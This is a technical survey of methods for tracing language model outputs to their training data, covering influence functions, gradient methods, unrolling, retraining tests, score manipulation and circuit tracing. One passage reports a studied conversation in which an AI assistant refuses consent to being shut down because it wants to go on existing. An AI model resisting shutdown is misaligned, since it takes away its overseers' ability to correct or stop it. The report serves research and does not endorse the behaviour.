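The calculation needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient of f, not the inverse itself. Once a program has computed that product for a question, it can compare it with the gradient of each training example. Koh and Liang approximate the product by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian, which doesn't require constructing the full Hessian. But each multiplication takes at least as much computation as a gradient, an accurate answer can take thousands of multiplications, and the process must be repeated for every new question.

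Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces the huge matrix with small ones that a program can invert directly. It approximates the matrix by treating the network's layers as unrelated, which leaves one block per layer. The gradient of a layer's weights combines the layer's inputs with the error signals that flow back to its outputs. K-FAC treats the inputs and error signals as statistically independent, so it can replace each block with one small matrix for the inputs and another for the error signals. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block has 16 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 17 million in total.

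Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures how much the gradients vary along each one. This adds 4 million numbers for the same layer. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as the older iterative approach and orders of magnitude faster, which let them apply influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application was to image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues included only the parameters of the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer that process each token position separately, and held the attention parameters fixed. The multilayer perceptrons contain most of the model's parameters, but the scores omit any influence that works through attention.

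After that, computing the training gradients takes the most compute. Computing one for every sequence in the corpus would take as much compute as pretraining the model, and a naive program would repeat this for every question. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways around this. One was to keep only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the question, using a variant of the BM25 keyword score. This filter discards the documents that a keyword search would miss. The other was to run through a large unfiltered sample once, comparing each training gradient with many questions at the same time. They compressed the questions' gradients to fit hundreds of them into memory, with negligible error in the scores.

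### Comparing gradients without the full curvature

The simplest shortcut is to drop the Hessian and take the dot product of the two gradients, ∇f(θ) and ∇L(z, θ). Two texts get a high score if they push the parameters in the same direction. Gradient similarity needs only the final parameters and the training texts, but it assumes the parameters move equally easily in all directions. In Koh and Liang's test on 1s and 7s, scores that left out H⁻¹ made the same assumption, which made harmful training images look helpful.

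TracIn applies the same comparison over the course of training. If a training step uses example z with learning rate η, the loss on a test text changes by approximately

−η ∇L(test, θ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ)

so z helped if the two gradients point the same way. Adding up the contributions of every step that used z would require the parameters at each of those steps. The practical version uses a handful of saved checkpoints:

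TracIn score of z = Σ η(t) ∇L(test, θ(t))ᵀ ∇L(z, θ(t)), summed over checkpoints t

Barez and colleagues note that relying on selected checkpoints can make TracIn's estimate less accurate. TracIn also measures only the immediate effect of each training step, not how that step changed what the model learned later. It needs no matrix inversion, but it does require saved checkpoints and learning rates.

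Every method so far has to handle gradients as large as the model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a billion parameters produces a two-gigabyte gradient for each document. Random projection multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers, while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. A program can then store these lists and reuse them for later questions.

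Datamodels, introduced in 2022, train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear regression that predicts an output from which examples were present. Each coefficient is one example's influence. TRAK, introduced in 2023, approximates this method. It treats a trained model's output as a linear function of its parameters, projects the gradients to fewer dimensions, and averages the estimates over a few separately trained models to reduce the effect of chance. According to Barez and colleagues, TRAK matches the quality of datamodels with much less compute. But even a few extra training runs are too many for an outsider studying one large commercial model.

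Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar (2025) to trace a model's outputs to its pretraining data. It also projects the gradients randomly, and it uses the projected gradients to approximate the Hessian. The resulting matrix is small enough to invert, but it can represent only the curvature that the projection preserves.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *dattri-LLM* how far software has reduced the computing resources needed. Their library ran gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four graphics processors. Part of the saving comes from storing a layer's inputs and error signals separately and combining them only when that uses fewer resources. This doesn't change the scores. But each run covered only 512 training sequences of 512 tokens, about 262,000 tokens in total, so the size of the corpus is becoming a bigger obstacle than the size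 of the model.

### Following the whole training run

An influence function depends only on the final parameters, so it gives a document the same score whether the model trained on it in the first hour or the last. Unrolling methods follow the example's effect from the step where the model trained on it to the end of the run. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the basic estimate for an example z that the model met at step s of a run with T steps:

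L(test; θ without z at step s) − L(test; θ) ≈ η(s) ∇L(test, θ(T))ᵀ [Π (I − η(t) H(t))] ∇L(z, θ(s))

The term on the right is the shift that z caused in the parameters at step s. The product in square brackets converts this into the resulting shift at the end of training. It has one factor for each later step t, and H(t) is the Hessian at that step. For example, in a direction with curvature 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the shift by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so about a tenth of it remains after ten steps. In flat directions, the shift can persist almost unchanged. The final gradient converts the remaining shift into a change in the test loss.

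The method estimates how a particular training run would have turned out if the training example z had been left out of one update, with every other batch in the same order. This makes it more useful for explaining one deployed model than for learning what the data would do on average.

Unrolling works even if the model hasn't reached a minimum, but it requires a record of the run, including the batches, their order and the learning rates. The formula also has to match the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Most formulas assume the simple update rule of stochastic gradient descent, but developers almost always use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW, called AdamW-influence, whose scores agreed better with retraining in all four settings they tried.

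SOURCE (2024) reduces the computation by approximating how an example's influence carries through later updates, while MAGIC (2025) aims for near-optimal estimates. In tests on GPT-2 by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, AdamW-influence took less time than MAGIC, and its estimates agreed with the results of retraining about as well. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter model, but every run they unrolled was a single pass over 512 sequences in batches of 32. That is 16 updates, far fewer than pretraining a large model takes.

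| Method | Main assumption | Records needed besides the training texts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence function | Layers are independent, and the model stays close to its final state | Final parameters | Fitting the curvature once, then a gradient for every candidate text |
| Gradient similarity | Curvature can be ignored | Final parameters | A gradient for every candidate text |
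| TracIn | A few checkpoints represent the run | Checkpoints and learning rates | A gradient for every text at every checkpoint |
| TRAK | Outputs change in a straight line with the parameters | Several trained models | Training those models, then projecting gradients for each |
| TrackStar | Projected gradients keep the relevant curvature | Final parameters | A gradient for every text, which later questions can reuse |
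| Unrolling | Small changes carry through the run in a straight line | Batches, order, learning rates and optimiser settings | Working back through every training step |

Outsiders can usually use the methods that rely on final parameters if the developer has released both the model and its training data. Few outsiders could unroll a training run, because that requires the full log, which probably only the developer has.

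### Training the model on its own output

All of these methods except datamodels compute gradients for the training texts. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training the model on its own output and measuring how its loss on the training data changes.

The influence formula itself suggests why this could work. If f is the loss on an output x, the influence of a training example z is

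−∇L(x, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The Hessian is symmetric, so exchanging x and z leaves the number unchanged. A small amount of training on the output should therefore affect the loss on the example as much as the same amount of training on the example affects the loss on the output. The symmetry is exact only for very small changes. For real training steps it is a hypothesis, which Ko and colleagues proposed in 2024 and called mirrored influence.

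DABGO, a method from Berdoz and colleagues, makes two copies of the model and trains both on the generated text for ten steps, one to make the text more likely and the other to make it less likely. It uses a rough estimate of curvature, with one number per parameter, to limit the damage to everything else the model has learned. It then computes the loss of each training passage under both copies and ranks the passages by the absolute difference. Computing a loss takes less compute than computing a gradient, but the copies are specific to one output, so DABGO has to go through the whole corpus again for each new output. Taking the absolute difference also discards the sign, so a high rank does not show whether a passage made the output more or less likely.

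They tested DABGO on two small GPT-2-style models. One was trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts, which differ mostly in their facts, and the other on 2 million tokens of Project Gutenberg books, which vary more in style. For each generated text, they updated the trained model once more on the highest-ranked training passages and measured how much the text's probability changed in either direction. The table gives the average change as a percentage of the original probability. Gecko is a search method that compares passages by meaning.

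| Method | Wikipedia, top passage | Wikipedia, top 20 | Gutenberg, top passage | Gutenberg, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

For facts, a keyword search found the single passage with the largest effect, and DABGO did only slightly better on the top 20. An investigator tracing a fact such as the date of a bridge might therefore start with a keyword search, which takes little compute. For style, where no keyword identifies the source, DABGO did much better than keyword search once the test included many passages.

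The comparison is biased towards DABGO, though. By the symmetry above, the effect of one more update on a passage is nearly the quantity DABGO uses to rank passages. TrackStar also ran without the question-specific part of its curvature estimate. The Gutenberg model was so easy to disturb that even random passages changed the probabilities by over 40%. DABGO also did better in a small retraining check on four generated texts.

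### What the influential documents look like

Researchers have used these scores to study whether models copy from particular documents or combine more general lessons from many. Their conclusions depend on the scores being roughly right, which is disputed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*

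Grosse and colleagues (2023) were the first to estimate the influence of training examples in models with tens of billions of parameters. In one conversation they studied, a person asks an AI assistant for its consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses, saying it would like to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training sequences shared short strings of words with the conversation but had little to do with its subject. One came from a news story about a governing coalition that had "no right to continue existing", and another from a history of Anglican bishops in America.

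For the 52-billion-parameter model, the training sequence with the highest estimated influence came from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay. The next described a man close to death in a desert. Both shared few words with the conversation, but Grosse and colleagues thought both were about wanting to go on living. They found that larger models showed the same shift towards abstraction in programming, mathematics and role-playing, and across languages.

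The experiment leaves open whether the assistant learned to resist shutdown from science fiction. The assistant had been fine-tuned, but the researchers computed influence on the pretrained model, so they could not see what fine-tuning had contributed. They also searched only part of the pretraining corpus and expect that they missed sequences more influential than those they found. The influence was spread over many documents, which led them to suggest that typical behaviour does not come from memorising a handful of texts.

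EK-FAC treats layers as independent, so an example's total influence is a sum with one term per layer, and researchers can see how much each layer contributes. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was divided about evenly between layers when averaged over many questions, though any one behaviour may still depend more on some layers than others. Sequences that were influential in the lowest and highest layers tended to share wording with the question, while the more abstract connections were concentrated in the middle layers.

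Researchers can also divide the score among the tokens of a training sequence, which helps them find the relevant phrase in a long document. Token scores are harder to interpret because each one reflects information from the whole sequence. Attention may gather that information at a punctuation mark, which is then scored in place of the words the information came from. Grosse and colleagues learned little from the sign of individual token scores.

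Word order mattered more than expected. A training sequence had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. Reversing the order reduced the influence almost to zero. If this holds for Marlow Ferry, a page that reads "the bridge at Marlow Ferry opened in 1931" would influence the model's answer, but one that reads "1931 saw the opening of the bridge at Marlow Ferry" would have hardly any effect. A keyword search would treat the two pages as equally relevant.

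In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis et al. (2024) estimated how much pretraining documents influenced models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical reasoning questions. They studied models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, scoring documents from a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens. For factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each question. For reasoning questions, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on answers to other questions of the same type. The top-ranked documents for reasoning questions often contained procedures, such as a formula or a piece of code showing how to obtain a solution.

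This pattern is expected if a model learns a method from many demonstrations and then applies it to new numbers. A model that looked up each answer separately would instead show the pattern seen for the factual questions. Ruis and colleagues describe the models' approach as a generalisable strategy unlike retrieval. The size of the sample limits the case against retrieval, because 2.5 billion tokens is about 0.05% of a corpus the size of OLMo's, and the rest could contain documents with the exact answers. The similarity across questions is stronger evidence against retrieval, because a document that merely contained the answer to one problem would not be expected to help with the others.

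## How well influence estimates agree with retraining

An influence score predicts how a model would behave if someone changed its training data and retrained it. Retraining the largest models even once costs too much to check these predictions directly, so researchers test the methods on small models or short fine-tuning runs, where they can remove the data, retrain and measure what changes.

### Comparing predictions with retrained models

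In the simplest test, researchers remove one training example, retrain the model and record how much its output changes. They repeat this for other examples, then correlate the measured changes with those predicted by the influence estimates. Many use the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

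A rank correlation ignores the size of the changes. In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the formula underestimated the effect of each removal by a third, but it put the three removals in the right order, so its rank correlation would be 1. A high correlation is therefore evidence that one page mattered more than another, but it does not show that removing either would have changed the model's answer.

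Removing a single example usually has an effect too small to distinguish from chance. The linear datamodelling score, introduced with TRAK in 2023, avoids this by removing many examples at once. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and train a model on each subset S. The method under test predicts each model's output by adding up scores:

predicted output for S = Σ score(z), summed over the examples z in S

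linear datamodelling score = rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the subsets

Comparing influence estimates with retraining on random subsets measures a method's average accuracy, which may reveal little about its accuracy for a single disputed document. It is also a weak test for overdetermination, because a random half of the corpus will seldom leave out every copy of a widely repeated text.

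### What the usual formula estimates

Large networks rarely reach the minimum that the derivation of influence functions assumes. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much this matters. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits, removed 20 random examples one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the changes given by three alternatives: retraining from scratch without the example, continuing to train the finished network without it, and the proximal Bregman response function, the modified objective described in the previous section. The table gives the rank correlation of the influence estimates with each.

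| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the finished network | Modified objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The table covers only 20 removals per network, so its small differences mean little, but the estimates clearly did not predict the results of retraining from scratch. They did predict retraining results for logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has a single minimum.

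For Marlow Ferry, the modified objective corresponds to asking how the finished model's answer would change if someone adjusted the model to fit the page slightly less well and changed nothing else.

Bae and colleagues traced the disagreement with retraining to five sources. Three arise because influence estimates measure something other than the effect of retraining from scratch. Retraining can reach a different solution, whereas the formula considers only small changes to the existing one. The term that makes the Hessian invertible also limits how far the parameters can move. And if training stopped early, continuing it without the example mostly shows the effect of further training. The other two sources are errors in the calculation, from the linear approximation and from inverting the Hessian approximately. In most of the networks, these errors were at least ten times smaller than the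 first three differences.

They conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the one people meant to ask, and that the answers are still useful for finding mislabelled examples. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't support the claim that the model would have given the right date if the page had never been in the corpus. That claim is about retraining from scratch, where the correlations were close to zero. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that researchers should state which quantity they want before judging how well a method approximates it.

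### Removing a grammatical pattern or a fact

Bae and colleagues worked with small networks, most of which classified images. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) later tested influence methods on language model pretraining in *Under the Influence*. They selected a property of text, such as a grammatical pattern, then trained one model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences without that property. If the first model handled the pattern correctly and the second did not, the removed sentences must have contributed to the ability, and a good attribution method should rank them highly.

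The models used the GPT-2 architecture, had up to 356 million parameters, and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. Each grammar test used a pair of sentences that differ in one respect, and a model was correct if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The smallest models had barely learned some of the patterns. With 68 million tokens, the model trained on unfiltered text chose correctly between sentences like "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" 58.1% of the time, and filtering out the relevant sentences raised this to 61.7%. At 5.6 billion tokens, the same filtering lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 49.9%, which is no better than guessing.

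They then looked only at the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each pair, they ranked five million training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. For the largest models, the table shows the share of the top ten training sentences that had the property. K-FAC is the simpler version of the curvature estimate EK-FAC.

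| Example pair | Accuracy with and without the property's sentences | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% and 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% and 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% and 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% and 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

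The researchers had identified sentences with reflexive pronouns such as "himself" by looking for the pronouns, which made them easy for a keyword search to find, and BM25 found them 100% of the time. BM25 did about as well as K-FAC on the question pattern and worse than the best influence method on the other two patterns.

For facts, they used a benchmark of relations between two named things, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They kept only relations whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences, and trained another pair of models on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which supports far more of the facts. The filter removed every sentence naming both things and, for less common names, sentences naming only one. With the best influence method, TrackStar, at most 35% of the top ten results named both things for the openly licensed corpus and 26% for Wikipedia.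 These rates are far above chance, since the sentences removed for all the facts together made up only about 1% of either corpus, but most of the top results still did not name both things.

Tests on larger models support the same conclusion. Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues note that, in these models, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

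An investigator would also have less information than these researchers, who subtracted the influence on an incorrect sentence. That requires knowing the correct answer and writing a counterpart that differs only in the relevant respect. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results for facts and two of the grammatical patterns, but was not enough for "anymore" and "himself".

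### Why an influential example may lack the property

Many sentences that counted as misses were still related to the question. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns, and so to prefer "himself". A sentence with a negation but no "anymore" could similarly help a model learn the second pattern in the table. For Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top ten sentences under K-FAC named only one of the two things the fact connects. A model can learn from such sentences that Paris is a common answer to questions about capitals without learning which country it is the capital of.

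Some of the remaining matches were probably side effects of the calculation. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers had scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text than in a long one. The filters also made mistakes. In a hand-annotated sample, the filter for the question pattern found only 62% of the sentences it should have removed, so some apparent misses may have been examples of the pattern.

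Sindlinger and colleagues judged the relevance of the indirectly related sentences by their content and did not retrain without them. Their finding that most misses were relevant is therefore weaker evidence than the drop in accuracy after removing a whole pattern.

The facts were also hard to remove. Filtering lowered accuracy from 18.8% to 15.1% for the openly licensed corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia, so the models retained most of the facts even after the filter removed nearly every sentence that could obviously have taught them. The filter may have missed unusual forms of the names, or the models may have inferred the answers from related facts. For Marlow Ferry, the most influential documents might be a page about the town that never mentions the bridge and several pages about other bridges that opened in 1931. Removing all of them might still not change the answer.

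### Scores that change from run to run

Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed, so their percentages could shift in another run. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK gave inconsistent scores when the order of the training data changed. In one comparison, an example had high influence in a run where it appeared early and much lower influence in a run where it appeared later.

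One response is to average over several runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that averaging can miss an example's effect. They treat each training run as a random draw from the models that the data could produce, and define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions of outputs with and without it. In a small regression task, removing the example with the most influence on the distribution shifted the average output only modestly but made the outputs vary much more between runs. Removing a different example shifted the average most.

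Suppose that with the Marlow Ferry page in the corpus, every training run produces a model that assigns 1931 a probability of about 50%. Without the page, half the models assign it almost 0% and the other half almost 100%. The average probability stays about the same, so an average-based score would be close to zero, although removing the page changes nearly every model.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that influence functions approximate what unrolling would give after a long training run, without requiring the loss to have a single minimum. This may help explain why the scores are often informative even though their original derivation does not apply. But the researchers' experiments used small networks on tasks such as predicting the strength of concrete. The distribution also describes all the models a developer might have trained, while a complaint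 about a wrong date is about the one they released.

### Errors that accumulate during training

Unrolling methods follow one training run, so they are better suited to investigating a complaint about a single model. Deng and colleagues looked for the source of these methods' errors by repeating training runs with one example left out of one update and comparing the results with the estimates.

The largest avoidable error came from using the standard formula, which assumes stochastic gradient descent, for models trained with AdamW. The table gives rank correlations with the retraining results for these models at the highest and lowest learning rates tested in each setting.

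| Model and data | Standard formula, highest rate | AdamW formula, highest rate | Standard formula, lowest rate | AdamW formula, lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 0.075 | 0.205 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.372 | 0.734 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.156 | 0.276 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

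Even with the right formula, the estimate treats each update as a straight line. A higher learning rate makes every step longer and this approximation less accurate, and the errors add up over the remaining steps. Scores are therefore most reliable for examples the model sees near the end of training. If the model trained on the Marlow Ferry page early in a long pretraining run, the page's score would be among the least reliable.

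Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error in each example's score without retraining. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so an analyst with the training log could use it to identify the least reliable scores. No attribution formula can remove the small part of the error that comes from rounding and from processors whose results vary slightly between runs.

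### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting influential examples

If a method has identified the examples behind a behaviour, deleting them should weaken the behaviour and giving them more weight should strengthen it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviour was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on abstention. An example at one end of the ranking was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which the response declined to provide. An example at the other end was a question that invited the model to admit ignorance about two pieces of music, but the response described them anyway.

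In one test, models were retrained with 2.5% of the fine-tuning data from each end of the influence ranking either deleted or counted twice, keeping the order of the data fixed. The effects were weak and unstable, and sometimes went in the opposite direction to the prediction. When the examples were given other weights, the effects did not grow consistently with the weight.

Rewriting the responses worked much better. Luo and colleagues kept the selected questions and found that models abstained more often when every response was replaced with a refusal to answer, and less often when the responses were replaced with attempts to answer. Both effects were substantially larger than from rewriting randomly chosen examples, and they found a similar pattern for refusals of unsafe requests.

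The comparison with random examples suggests that the ranking identified places in the data where new responses would have a large effect. But a rewritten example teaches the model something the original did not, so the experiment does not show that the original examples produced the behaviour. Deleting the original examples tests that more directly, and here deletion largely failed.

One possible explanation for this failure is that other examples taught the same behaviour, so deleting the selected ones changed little. Another is that deleting 2.5% of the data is too large a change for a straight-line estimate. Bae and colleagues found that the error of such an estimate rose sharply as they removed more training data. In either case, adding up individual scores would not have predicted the effect of removing the group.

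### When methods disagree

Attribution methods also often disagree about which documents matter. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods from four families. One family compares gradients, another compares the model's internal activations, a third compares the output of separate models that represent a text's meaning as numbers, and the fourth compares texts by the words they share. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets and had every method score the same 1,000 documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

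Methods within a family agreed moderately on the full ranking of the documents. Agreement was low between families, and negligible between gradient methods and those that compare meaning. This pattern varied little across base models, so it is probably due to the methods themselves.

Schoenegger and Roth also took random pairs of documents and tested whether one method's scores could predict which of the two another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when a method based on shared words was paired with one based on meaning. High accuracy need not mean that two methods agree, because the test fits a separate weight for each question and the weight can be negative. Two methods with exactly opposite rankings could therefore predict each other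 perfectly.

When the researchers read the matching documents, they found that keyword search often matched on instructions that recur throughout a dataset. Gradient methods sometimes grouped safety refusals with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff, which are a similar type of response but on a different subject.

Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models without the highly ranked documents, so their comparison cannot show which family is right. They suggest that each family captures a different kind of influence and that a full picture may require both. But combining methods that have not passed a retraining test does not make them valid. For Marlow Ferry, a keyword search might return the local history page, while a gradient method might return confident answers about other bridges. Both results could be relevant, because the model may have learned the date from the page and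 the habit of stating one from the other documents.

### Gaming the scores

If a company pays data providers according to their influence scores, each provider has a reason to inflate its own. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) presents two ways to do this. In the Shadow Attack, the provider knows roughly what kind of data the company uses. It trains models on similar data and uses them to work out which changes to its own data will raise its score. This increased the provider's compensation by at least 200% in tests on image classification and text generation. In the Outlier Attack, the provider only needs to be able to query the company's model. Many attribution methods tend to give unusual examples high scores, and the attack exploits this. It increased compensation by 185% to 643%.

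*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) describes successful attacks on influence functions themselves, but only for logistic regression, and leaves large models to future work. Neither result shows that someone could hide the influence of a harmful document in a large pretraining corpus. But they do show that an analyst should not assume the scores are free of manipulation when the people who supply the data or the model have a stake in them.

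Schoenegger and Roth warn that somebody acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the desired claim after others had given negative results. A party to a dispute may therefore be able to mislead without tampering with anything. Suppose that each of twelve methods has a 5% chance of wrongly ranking an irrelevant page near the top. If their errors were independent, the chance of at least one such error would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Related methods tend to make the same errors, which lowers the figure, but an analyst can also adjust each method's settings, including the layers included, the sample of the corpus, the wording of the question and the scaling of the gradients. Scaling helped to push fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." into the top ten.

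### When a score deserves weight

A high score for the Marlow Ferry page would be good evidence of a removal effect if the same method, with the same settings, had already predicted the results of retraining for similar models and questions. A developer could test this on smaller models trained on the same corpus with the same optimiser. The test should cover short factual answers in particular, because K-FAC's success rate in the study by Sindlinger and colleagues ranged from 30% to 86% across just four grammatical patterns. The analyst would still have to assume that the result holds for the larger model.

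The analyst should choose the method and its settings before seeing any scores, and disclose every method tried. The page's score means little by itself, so it should be compared with the scores of similar pages that could not have supplied the date, such as histories of other towns. A keyword search is a useful second comparison because it takes little compute and sometimes does better. If other checkpoints or training runs are available, the page should rank highly in those too. For a claim about one released model, an unrolling method that matches the optimiser is preferable if the developer kept the training log.

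Copies, paraphrases and translations of a page need to be tested together, ideally by removing them all and retraining a smaller model. If the answer changes, the retraining result is better evidence than the influence score that prompted the test.

A low score is harder to interpret. The page may have had no effect, or the model may have learned the same date from another page. The method may also have left out the parameters through which the page affected the model, as the EK-FAC scores of Grosse and colleagues left out the attention parameters. And if the analyst scored only a sample of the corpus, as researchers usually do, the sample may not include the page that supplied the date.

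## What features and circuits in a finished model show about its training

Influence scores require the training texts, which most developers keep private. An analyst who has only a finished model's parameters can still run the model on any prompt, record its activations, and change or delete components to test what an answer depends on. The texts that analysts use to name a feature can also come from any collection, and may have played no part in forming that feature.

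### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

In March 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a method for tracing how a model computes a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to an answer and how strongly each one affected the next. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin".

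The researchers first built a replacement model with parts that are easier to interpret. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network similar to a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts the output of the model's multilayer perceptrons rather than reconstructing the activations it receives. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. It replaces the multilayer perceptrons and leaves the attention heads unchanged.

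In tests on a smaller model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The researchers therefore added a correction at every layer and token position for each prompt, which made the output match the original's exactly. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which contribute to the answer, but nobody knows what they represent.

The researchers also held the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on the others, at the values the original model had computed for the prompt. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier in the graph:

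contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × strength of the connection from s to t

A full graph is too large to read, so a pruning program keeps only the features and connections with the most effect on the answer, including indirect effects. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains about a fifth less of the behaviour. The researchers then manually grouped features with similar roles.

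In the pruned graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capital cities, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the Texas features made "Austin" less likely, and replacing them with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento".

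This is good evidence that the model combined two facts rather than reciting a sentence about Dallas. A corpus search for the whole statement could therefore miss the sources. But the graph doesn't show where the model learned that Dallas is in Texas. An atlas, a weather report or a football page could have produced the same connection.

Researchers who find a mechanism in a finished model have to infer how training produced it. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model describes the textbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned this explanation from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing the addition. This is plausible, but Anthropic did not test it by changing the training data.

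For Marlow Ferry, an attribution graph could show whether the model took 1931 from the user's question or recalled it from training. It might also show that the model reached 1931 through the town hall's date. But Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

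### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An analyst who also has an earlier checkpoint can learn more about training. Model diffing compares the internals of two related models, usually the same model before and after fine-tuning. Since the fine-tuned model starts from the original's parameters, fine-tuning must have produced any real difference between them.

Anthropic introduced one tool for this in 2024, the crosscoder. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once, with a single set of features but a separate direction for each feature in each model:

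original activations ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

fine-tuned activations ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

The number f₁ measures how active the first feature is on the current text, and b₁ and c₁ are its directions in the original and fine-tuned models. If both directions have a similar length, the models share the feature. If b₁ is close to zero, only the fine-tuned model seems to use it.

A crosscoder can label an old feature as new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model before and after its chat training. The penalty usually used in training a crosscoder to keep the number of active features low sometimes shrank a feature's direction in the original model to zero, even though that model used the feature. It could also split one shared concept into two features, one for each model.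 Replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest activations avoided most of these errors. The features that still looked new included ones for false information, personal questions and different kinds of refusal.

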